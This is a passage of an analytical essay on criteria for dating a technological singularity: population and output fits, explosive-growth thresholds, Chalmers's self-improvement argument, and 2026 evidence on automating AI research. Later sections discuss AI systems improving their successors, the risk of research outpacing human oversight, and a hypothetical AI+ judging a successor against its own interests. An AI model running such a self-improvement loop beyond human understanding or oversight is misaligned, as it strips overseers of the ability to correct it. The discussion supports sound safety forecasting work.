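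The table compares the curve with rounded estimates of actual population. The last column gives the yearly growth needed to stay on the curve.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |
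| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | infinite |

For more than thirty years, population stayed above the curve. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups in *Science* includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?* dates population's departure from the curve to around 2000.

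The growth rate had fallen behind the curve much earlier. It peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and from about the mid-1970s it was lower than the curve required. By then population was about 13 per cent above the curve, and that lead took another twenty years to disappear. A comparison of totals in 1987 would therefore have suggested that doomsday was still on schedule, a decade after growth had stopped following the pattern that predicted it.

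Population growth slowed because birth rates fell while people were getting richer and living longer, not because of shortages. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have fewer than two and a half now. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that the model failed because it ignored finite resources, which is a reasonable criticism of the equation but does not explain the slowdown. Sandberg reports the systems theorist Francis Heylighen's interpretation that parents switched from having many children to investing more in each one. Von Foerster's group calculated that a stable population would need families of just over two children, and thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to build a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to bring this about. Most countries have reached that family size, or come close to it, without such a mechanism.

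### More people, more ideas

The idea of coalitions against nature was vague. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more definite mechanism, which Sandberg sets out in equations. Let L be the population and A the level of technology. Total output is

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

where Y₀ is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the population less than doubles output because the amount of land stays the same.

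Kremer then makes two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: whenever output per person rises above subsistence, population grows until it is back there. Each improvement in technology therefore ends up as more people, and a 1 per cent rise in A supports (1 − α)/α per cent more of them. If α is one third, that is 2 per cent. The second assumption is that everyone has some chance of a useful idea and that ideas build on earlier ones, so technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, or dA/dt = BLA, where B is a constant. Putting the two together gives

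dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α]L²

This is the equation from the previous section with r = 2. A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so the modeled population reaches infinity in finite time.

Kremer also compared populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, which gave him evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. If more people produce more ideas, the larger groups should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them, around 1500. The order matched this prediction: the Old World, then the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and last Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania whose inhabitants had died out. These are only five cases, and the Old World had other advantages, including more animals worth domesticating.

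The Malthusian assumption was the one that stopped holding. Once extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, it no longer produced extra inventors at the old rate. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the natural conclusion that if population growth drove past acceleration, there is little reason to expect acceleration to resume now that fertility, not food, limits population.

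If AI systems can do research, a richer economy can once again turn its output into more researchers, by building computers instead of raising children. Sandberg's survey of growth models finds that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once "mental capital" can be copied. Kremer's model may therefore describe both the distant past and a possible future, but not the century or two between them.

### Other dates from other fits

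In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population together with economic and financial data and got a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", as when a material changes phase. They did not expect anything to become infinite. Bellina and colleagues later refitted several series, and two lists of milestones that had earlier given singularities in 2029 and 2027 now gave 2058 and 2016, respectively.

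| Fit | Data | Singularity | Stated margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von Foerster's group | Population to 1958 | 2026.87 | 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, economic and financial series | 2052 | 10 years |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population, 1000 to 2020 | 2084 | 0.6 years |
| Bellina and colleagues | World output, 700 to 2018 | 2048 | 0.4 years |
| Bellina and colleagues | 27 milestones since the Milky Way formed | 2058 | 18 years |
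| Bellina and colleagues | 20 transitions since life began | 2016 | 3 years |

The two population dates are 57 years apart, about ten times the larger margin of error. A statistical margin accounts for the scatter of the data around a curve but assumes the curve is the right one. Small changes to the equation also change the date considerably. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests trying a date around 2100 with a slightly different exponent, which also fits the population data reasonably well.

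The growth rate shows whether a series is still on its hyperbola. For a curve of the form C/(T − t), the rate is one divided by the number of years left until T. A population singularity in 2084 would be 64 years away in 2020, so population should then have been growing by 1.6 per cent a year, but it was growing by about 1 per cent. Bellina and colleagues similarly compare their model's prediction of about 120 million extra people a year with the actual average of 75 million for 2020 to 2023. They say that these figures align, although the prediction is about 60 per cent too high.

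World output, like population, had departed from the paper's curve before the paper appeared. The curve for output has the square of T − t in the denominator, which doubles the required growth rate. In 2018, with about 28 years left, the curve required output to grow by 7 per cent a year, but the actual rate was about 3 per cent.

### Thirty per cent a year

In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, Tom Davidson uses a growth threshold rather than a fitted date. He counts growth as explosive if gross world product, the combined output of all countries, rises by at least 30 per cent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a similar threshold in a 2023 review of the arguments. They compare the jump to this rate, about ten times the recent 3 per cent, to the one that came with the Industrial Revolution.

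At a steady annual growth rate g, output doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is 23 years at the present rate of 3 per cent and 2.6 years at an explosive rate of 30 per cent. Over an eighteen-year childhood, output would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the present rate and 112 at the explosive rate.

Davidson finds no good reason in economics to be confident that growth will stay near 3 per cent until 2100. Such confidence would imply equal confidence that nobody will build transformative AI this century. He says that, on one plausible economic view, we should expect sufficiently advanced AI to cause explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth resembles Kremer's, with AI workers in place of people. They examine nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they still think high confidence in explosive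 growth is unwarranted.

The threshold has to apply to the whole world, because a single country can grow very fast without anyone inventing a new kind of mind. Guyana's economy grew by more than 30 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 because oil companies had begun pumping from large offshore fields. The growth also has to last, or a rebound from a severe global slump might qualify.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of how growth accelerates. The test is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100 per cent. The four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the one-year doubling could satisfy the test by itself, because output would also at least double over any four-year period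 that included that year, provided it didn't shrink in the other three.

If growth in successive years is 12, 19, 28, 40, 60 and then 100 per cent, output more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow and people would have several years of obvious warning. If growth is instead 3, 3, 4 and 5 per cent and then 100 per cent, output rises by only 16 per cent in the four years before the jump, and the takeoff is fast. An economy that settled at 30 per cent growth would meet Davidson's criterion indefinitely without ever doubling in a year. Christiano's test therefore distinguishes gradual from sudden transitions, and growth can count as explosive without a one-year doubling.

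### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into long periods of exponential growth, or modes, separated by relatively quick transitions. In a 2000 paper, he estimated how long the economy took to double in each mode. For most of prehistory, he had to infer output from population estimates, which are uncertain.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
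| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another change of growth mode sped growth up by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson's criterion for a singularity would be such a change of mode, which does not require growth to become infinite and would stand out from any ordinary boom. By that criterion, at least two singularities would already have happened.

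Two speed-ups are very little to extrapolate from, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time used for the industrial mode. Hanson's figure of 6.3 years is an estimate of the pace towards which industry was heading, and the world economy has never sustained it. In an earlier essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he noted that over the last few centuries population had doubled roughly every 70 years and consumption per person roughly every 35, which implies that total consumption doubled about every 23 years. With a doubling time of 23 years, industry was only 39 times faster than farming, and the next mode would double the economy in anything from five weeks to seven months.

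The same essay explains why one spectacular invention might not be enough to bring about a much faster growth mode soon. Investors try to fund the best projects first, so the overall growth rate depends on the return from the worst project that still gets money. A technology would have to raise that return greatly, which means improving almost every form of capital. A machine that could do most kinds of work might do this, but one that could only prove theorems would not.

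### Nordhaus's six tests

Growth of 3 per cent a year shows that none of these thresholds has been crossed, but not whether one is near. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed six tests of whether a singularity is approaching in a paper that circulated from 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021. He defined the singularity as growth of 20 per cent a year, a doubling time of 3.8 years.

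His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. Growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If it is below 1, cheap computing makes labour the bottleneck, and growth slows to the pace labour allows. If it is above 1, firms buy so much more computing that it takes a growing share of their costs even as its price falls. Eventually the economy consists of information capital producing more information capital, and growth speeds up without limit.

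In one simulation, the amount of labour is constant, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, although workers' share of income is approaching zero. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The growth is super-exponential, but output stays finite at every date.

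The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues Nordhaus's project with monthly updates. It keeps three of his tests, drops the others and adds new ones. The table shows his results, based on data up to about 2015, beside the lab's assessment of 1 July 2026.

| Test: is this happening? | Nordhaus | Stanford lab, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous; estimates are close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to track |
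| 2. Productivity growth is rising | No; it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral; no break from recent levels |
| 3. Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| 4. The capital stock is growing ever faster relative to output | No; the ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Dropped, because the ratio might fall in an explosion |
| 5. Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century from dominance | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
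| 6. Industries outside computing show hidden productivity gains | No, up to 2014 | Dropped until better data exist |

Nordhaus also looked for acceleration on the demand side, which would occur if shoppers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. The share they spend on those goods has instead fallen slightly, which has slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 per cent a year.

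Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He estimated a date by extending the two positive trends in a straight line, which put capital's share of income at 80 per cent, the level at which growth took off in his simulation, around 2100. But a straight line is poorly suited to dating an acceleration, and growth in his own simulation stays steady for decades before it rises sharply. Commenters in *Are we approaching the singularity?* add that the tests rely on a fairly short run of data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. The fourth test may even look for a change in the wrong direction. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise, but the Stanford lab expects that it would eventually fall, because machines able to run an economy by themselves would get more output from each unit of capital.

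Of the lab's twelve indicators, two show strong evidence of transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, one would expect two or three to reach at least the mild level by chance, so six looks like more than noise. However, the lab compares recent values with the level of each trend in 2010, so a trend that simply continues counts as evidence. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising before 2019. A more direct indicator traces each dollar spent on electronics through the whole supply chain and measures the share that pays for capital instead of labour. That share is flat or slightly falling; at 100 per cent, machines would be making machines without human help. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

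### The American economy in late 2026

Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that American output rose by 1.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 4.3 per cent. At that rate, the economy would double in about 16 years. Quarterly rates vary widely, though. Brown's figures include 0.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2025, 4 per cent for the second and 0.2 per cent for the fourth.

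The official estimate of US third-quarter growth rose from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent in a month. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had received revised price data. The new data changed their estimate of how much software a given sum had bought, although firms had not actually bought more.

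Fast output growth alone would not pass Nordhaus's second test, which concerns productivity, because output can also rise when people work more hours or firms buy more equipment. In July the Stanford lab found no break from recent levels in either output per hour or total factor productivity. Nordhaus examined the latter, which is the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

The economists who follow these indicators most closely are not reassured by them. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, helped organise the statement announced in the lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Its signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Their warning is compatible with the indicators because the lab deliberately tracks measures that would eventually show a transformation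 and leaves out more speculative early signs.

### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected to this whole approach in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that the most important point is when people can no longer change how things turn out, and that this could come before growth speeds up. A company whose AI made it far more powerful than its rivals, or than governments, might hardly affect total output until it sold its products, built factories or used its power.

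Simple arithmetic supports the claim about delay. Suppose a new AI sector makes up 1 per cent of the world economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent and relative prices stay the same. World growth is 4 per cent in the first year, which would look like an ordinary good year, and then 5, 7, 10, 15 and 24 per cent in the next five. It first passes 30 per cent in the seventh year, when the sector is already more than 60 times its original size. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, although someone interested in the AI sector itself would have considered it fast from the beginning.

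Altman remarked that GDP might fall while life improves. In the interview that Sanders reports, he called AI "massively deflationary" and expected society to become much richer. Falling prices alone do not reduce growth as economists normally report it, because real GDP is adjusted for price changes. If the price of legal advice falls by 90% and people buy five times as much, spending on it halves but real output rises.

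Altman could still be right in two ways. First, if people get free advice from an AI system they already have instead of paying a lawyer, a transaction disappears from the accounts, which may lower measured output. Second, a sector's weight in total growth depends on its share of spending. If a sector doubles its output every year but has become so cheap that it accounts for 1 per cent of spending, it adds only about one percentage point to growth, however much it has changed people's lives. Nordhaus found that spending shifts slightly away from goods whose prices fall fast, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

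Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect a long delay for another reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. On this view, slow growth in output would accurately reflect AI's limited effect so far. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system, for example, won't treat many more patients until it reorganises its work around the system. Even if Kapoor and his colleagues agreed with Kokotajlo on every figure in the national accounts for the next five years, he would worry that something decisive had happened unseen, while they would say that most of AI's effects were still to come.

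A defender of the economic criterion can accept the delay and still find the criterion useful. A threshold of 30 per cent would mark when a transformation reached ordinary life rather than when it began in a laboratory. If the singularity means that human affairs can't go on as before, it seems reasonable to wait until they have visibly changed before declaring one. Measuring output also avoids a weakness of tests of AI ability, on which a model can score higher because it was trained on the questions.

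Interest rates offer a partial answer to the problem of timing. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more, and real interest rates should rise before growth does. The Stanford lab rates the current evidence as mild. Rates are high but within their historical range, and government borrowing could also push them up. Interest rates also would not help in Kokotajlo's worst case, because savers can only act on what they know.

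A defender of GDP as the measure can account for free and very cheap goods by using better accounts or physical quantities. The Stanford lab plans to add its own measure, GDP-B, to capture gains that standard accounts leave out. It already tracks electricity generation, which is growing slightly faster than its historical average. An economy of self-multiplying machines would need a great deal of power whatever its products cost. But electricity use doesn't weigh everything by what people are willing to pay for it, which is the main attraction of GDP.

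## Machines that surpass people and improve themselves

National accounts reflect AI only once people use it. Two other criteria concern the machines themselves. One dates the singularity from when some machine is more intelligent than any person, and the other from when machines build better machines, which build better ones in turn. Writers often treat these as a single event because I. J. Good's 1965 argument derives the second from the first, but either can happen alone.

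### From a clever machine to a feedback loop

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds a step that Good left out. Suppose people designed the first machine that surpasses them at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. It is no better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than any they can, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

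The word "people" is a weak point because Good compared his machine with any individual, however clever, while building AI systems takes companies with thousands of specialists. A machine that outdid each of those specialists might not outdo all of them working together. Copying the machine would probably close this gap. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel around the clock if there were enough computers to run them.

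Machines can improve themselves in a loop without being superhuman. For example, a program with the ability of a mediocre programmer might write a successor that is 1 per cent more efficient, and each successor might do the same every week. After a year the latest version would be 68 per cent more efficient than the first, but any good engineer could still outdo it. Chalmers accepts that recursive improvement could start far below the human level in this way, although he thinks it is not obvious that such limited systems could keep it going.

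Superhuman machines can also exist without a loop. A laboratory might build a machine that outthinks everyone, and a government might then ban the machine from AI research. Or the improvements might shrink, as in Walsh's example. If the machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, and its successor improves on it by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent, and so on, then no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original makers. These machines would permanently satisfy the first criterion but would satisfy the second only technically, because their improvement would not resemble an explosion.

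Chalmers's later *The Singularity: A Reply* combines both criteria, defining a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Neither the mediocre programmer nor the banned genius would meet this definition.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He suggests that AI++ should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

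1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if no "defeater" intervenes. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could be correct even if no one alive today sees the result.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define any of the three terms. The 2010 paper does define them, though its comparison with a mouse is too imprecise to show whether a particular system has reached AI++ or falls slightly short.

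Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine and engineers will eventually be able to emulate it, that is, simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour here, so he can leave aside whether the machine would be conscious. In 2010 he thought software was the main obstacle, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

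The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI with an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

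So far, experience has supported him on machine learning. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. People therefore had at least two separate ways to extend the method. The experiments do not show that either one keeps working above the human level, and some of the data gains came from finding and filtering human-written text.

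The third premise is Good's loop. Let δ be the ratio by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator in intelligence. Chalmers needs every machine in the series to be able to build one that exceeds it by at least δ, so that the gains compound. He assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis.

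If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the starting level, or roughly 24 years at six months per generation. If each is twice as good, it takes seven generations, or three and a half years. Chalmers does not expect the series to continue forever, because physics sets limits, but his argument only needs proportionality to last until AI++. He also concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first, so it has to use a scale that agrees reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

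Diminishing returns are the most obvious way for proportionality to fail. Chalmers considers them perhaps the most serious structural objection, but he suspects that a 10 per cent gain in ability would lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent. His evidence is that Alan Turing produced a computer where an average person would have produced nothing of importance. That comparison seems shaky, since Turing also had colleagues, predecessors and wartime funding for the machines.

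### What could stop it

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The definition is narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters would be true by definition.

Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational ones include nuclear war, accidents with new technology and shortages of energy or money. Motivational ones are disinclination and active prevention. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the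 United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

Some AI companies now propose a limited defeater of this kind for themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories each commit not to pass certain levels of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If laboratories kept such commitments, they might be able to run the self-improvement loop for some time before anyone ran it at full speed. A criterion based on ability would then give an earlier date than one based on actual use.

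Two other kinds of obstacle concern the abilities themselves. There may be no ability that amplifies itself as the loop requires, or such an ability may have little connection with anything else people care about. A machine could become very good at writing programs, including programs like itself, without becoming wiser about politics. Chalmers admits that we don't know how strongly different abilities are correlated.

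### Whether minds can be ranked

The first criterion assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Riemer and Peter deny that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale. In an article the University of Sydney republished as *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they add that the two kinds of intelligence have different origins. People learn continuously, through bodies that have needs, while an AI model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes.

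Whether a machine surpasses a person overall can depend on how much weight each kind of task gets. Suppose a person scores 70 out of 100 on each of two kinds of task, and a machine scores 95 on the first and 40 on the second. If the two kinds count equally, the person is ahead by 70 to 67.5. If the first kind gets 60 per cent of the weight, the machine is ahead by 73 to 70. The ranking changed only because the weights did, and no set of weights is obviously correct for all intellectual work.

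But if the machine scored 95 and 75, it would be ahead whatever the weights. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking, in which some pairs can't be compared, a partial order. Good's definition requires the machine to surpass any human at every intellectual activity, so it uses only the comparisons that a partial order allows and doesn't need a single scale. The lack of such a scale is an objection to the claim that machines have already passed us because they are ahead on average, or ahead at the things that impress us most.

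But Good's version is very demanding. A machine that excelled at everything except judging whether a joke would offend a particular family would not qualify. Most writers soften "every" to "nearly all", which is sensible but brings back the problem of weights, because somebody has to decide which failures are too minor to matter.

Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated depends on the measure used. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, where a straight line fitted the trend best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such conditions.

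Chalmers anticipated the objection and restated his argument so that it doesn't require deciding whether a machine is more intelligent than a person in general. He replaced intelligence with two specific abilities, G and H. Systems with more G can create systems with even more G. People care about H for its own sake, and large enough increases in G bring increases in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode unless something prevents it, and H will increase as a result.

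This moves the question from general intelligence to the ability to build AI, which also combines several skills. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If building a successor requires both skills, an average of the two success rates is weak evidence of whether agents could do it alone.

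### How much people still do

The second criterion must specify how much human help is allowed. Programmers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so machines contributing to their successors cannot by itself mark a new era. Requiring AI to do all the work would set a clear limit, but the criterion would then ignore every earlier stage.

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The table matches evidence from their paper and two news reports to these stages. Udinmwen and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) report the OpenAI findings, which come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November.

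| Stage | What AI did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing ideas | Helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra | Supplied the sampled ideas behind the earlier GPT-6 Astra |
| Designing experiments and writing code | Finished about a quarter of complex inference-coding tasks at OpenAI | Stepped in on the rest, or gave them up |
| Running experiments | Passed 79 per cent of training-run checks at OpenAI; repaired and tested a broken pipeline at Anthropic | Decided whether to deploy the repair |
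| Analysing results | Drew charts and found patterns across experiments | Decided what was worth pursuing; some complained of agents' poor research judgement |

The first row suggests the most important change. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas behind one model but gave an AI agent part of the credit for the next. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

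Working hours give a very different impression. The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. If the researcher also works eight hours, agents account for about 85 per cent of their combined hours. But an agent that runs all night on a useless experiment adds as many hours as one that makes a discovery, so this share is weak evidence of who is responsible for the progress.

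Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development is led by its model Claude, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. That share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, with each task weighted by the human working time it represents. The ratings come partly from Claude itself, so an outsider might reasonably want an independent assessment.

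OpenAI's best-known figure covers tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate to agents. Between March and October, the share that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight. The mix of tasks also changed, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could each explain part of the rise.

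Better delegation alone could double the success rate. Suppose agents always finish 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If 26 per cent of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23 per cent. If researchers learn to delegate better and 72 per cent of the tasks are easy, the rate is 46 per cent, even though the agents have not improved. This is an extreme case, and it is hard to believe that agents did not improve from March to October, but the doubling does not measure how much they improved.

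Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence from a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet fully automate AI R&D. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. This is a problem for a criterion that relies on measuring them, because the tests could stop being informative before AI reaches the threshold.

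### Fourteen ways to measure automation

Because any single test has weaknesses, Chan and colleagues propose tracking fourteen measures together. Some are experiments, such as comparing the performance of AI systems alone, people alone, and teams of both. If the mixed teams stop outperforming the AI systems, people are no longer adding much on those tasks. Other measures come from company records, including how much time researchers spend on different activities, the share of research spending that goes on computing, and the list of actions that AI systems may take without approval.

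Any one of these measures can mislead. A company may spend a larger share on computing because chips have become scarce, and it may employ fewer researchers because it is short of money. Public benchmarks can leak into training data, and real research has vaguer goals and longer delays than benchmark tasks do. Several measures changing together would be stronger evidence. Chan and colleagues worry about the combination of AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers finding more defects in its work.

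Much of the paper is about oversight, which requires people to understand the research and control it. Automation can narrow the gap between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets, since agents leave detailed logs and researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time checking. It can also widen the gap if the results are hard to follow, arrive too fast to review, or come from code that no human has worked on directly.

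This suggests grading the loop by how well people understand the work, rather than by hours or tasks. A company might still have people sign off on every training run even though none of them could explain why the new method works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) comes close to this idea. It objects that the proposed metrics give no clear threshold for when automation has gone too far, and that nobody controls the pace of development by requiring evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. By that standard, a person's sign-off would count as human participation only if they had passed some test of comprehension.

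### Whether AI research is getting faster

A loop counts as an explosion only if its results escalate, which depends on more than how much of the work AI does. Partial automation can speed up research only so much. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90 per cent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by a hundred. Full automation removes the human limit, and the speed then depends on the machines and their experiments. This is the best reason to treat full automation as a real threshold, since automating the last few per cent of the work can increase the speed more than automating all the rest.

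With Anthropic's figure, the formula implies that research would go only 1.35 times as fast if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people got no help with the rest. According to The Rundown AI, a November assessment by METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon tests, put Anthropic's rate of improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but if both are roughly right, either AI is also speeding up the work that people lead or something other than automation is contributing.

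METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained this way, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. No one attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were not good enough then.

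This is a good objection because it explains both breaks with one cause, and also explains why neither company has sped up twice. AI could still have contributed. One could try to isolate its contribution by estimating the technique's effect at OpenAI and subtracting that from Anthropic's speedup, but with noisy data and only one break at each company, the result would be guesswork.

Code output can mislead in the same way. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, a large gain but far less than eightfold. METR also found that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in one popular benchmark.

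Google DeepMind's statements about recursive self-improvement appear to conflict. Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports the laboratory's finding that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Both could be true. If each advance takes 20 per cent more work than the last, and AI supplies the extra work, progress stays on its old trend only because AI is helping, so self-improvement could grow without progress speeding up. The two statements may also refer to different months or use the term differently, since helping to build a successor is a much weaker condition than speeding up the whole laboratory.

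### What pretraining loss can show

The most striking sign of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, a measure that does not depend on who did the research. In pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often express this as perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. A model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone guessing among four equally likely options.

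In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

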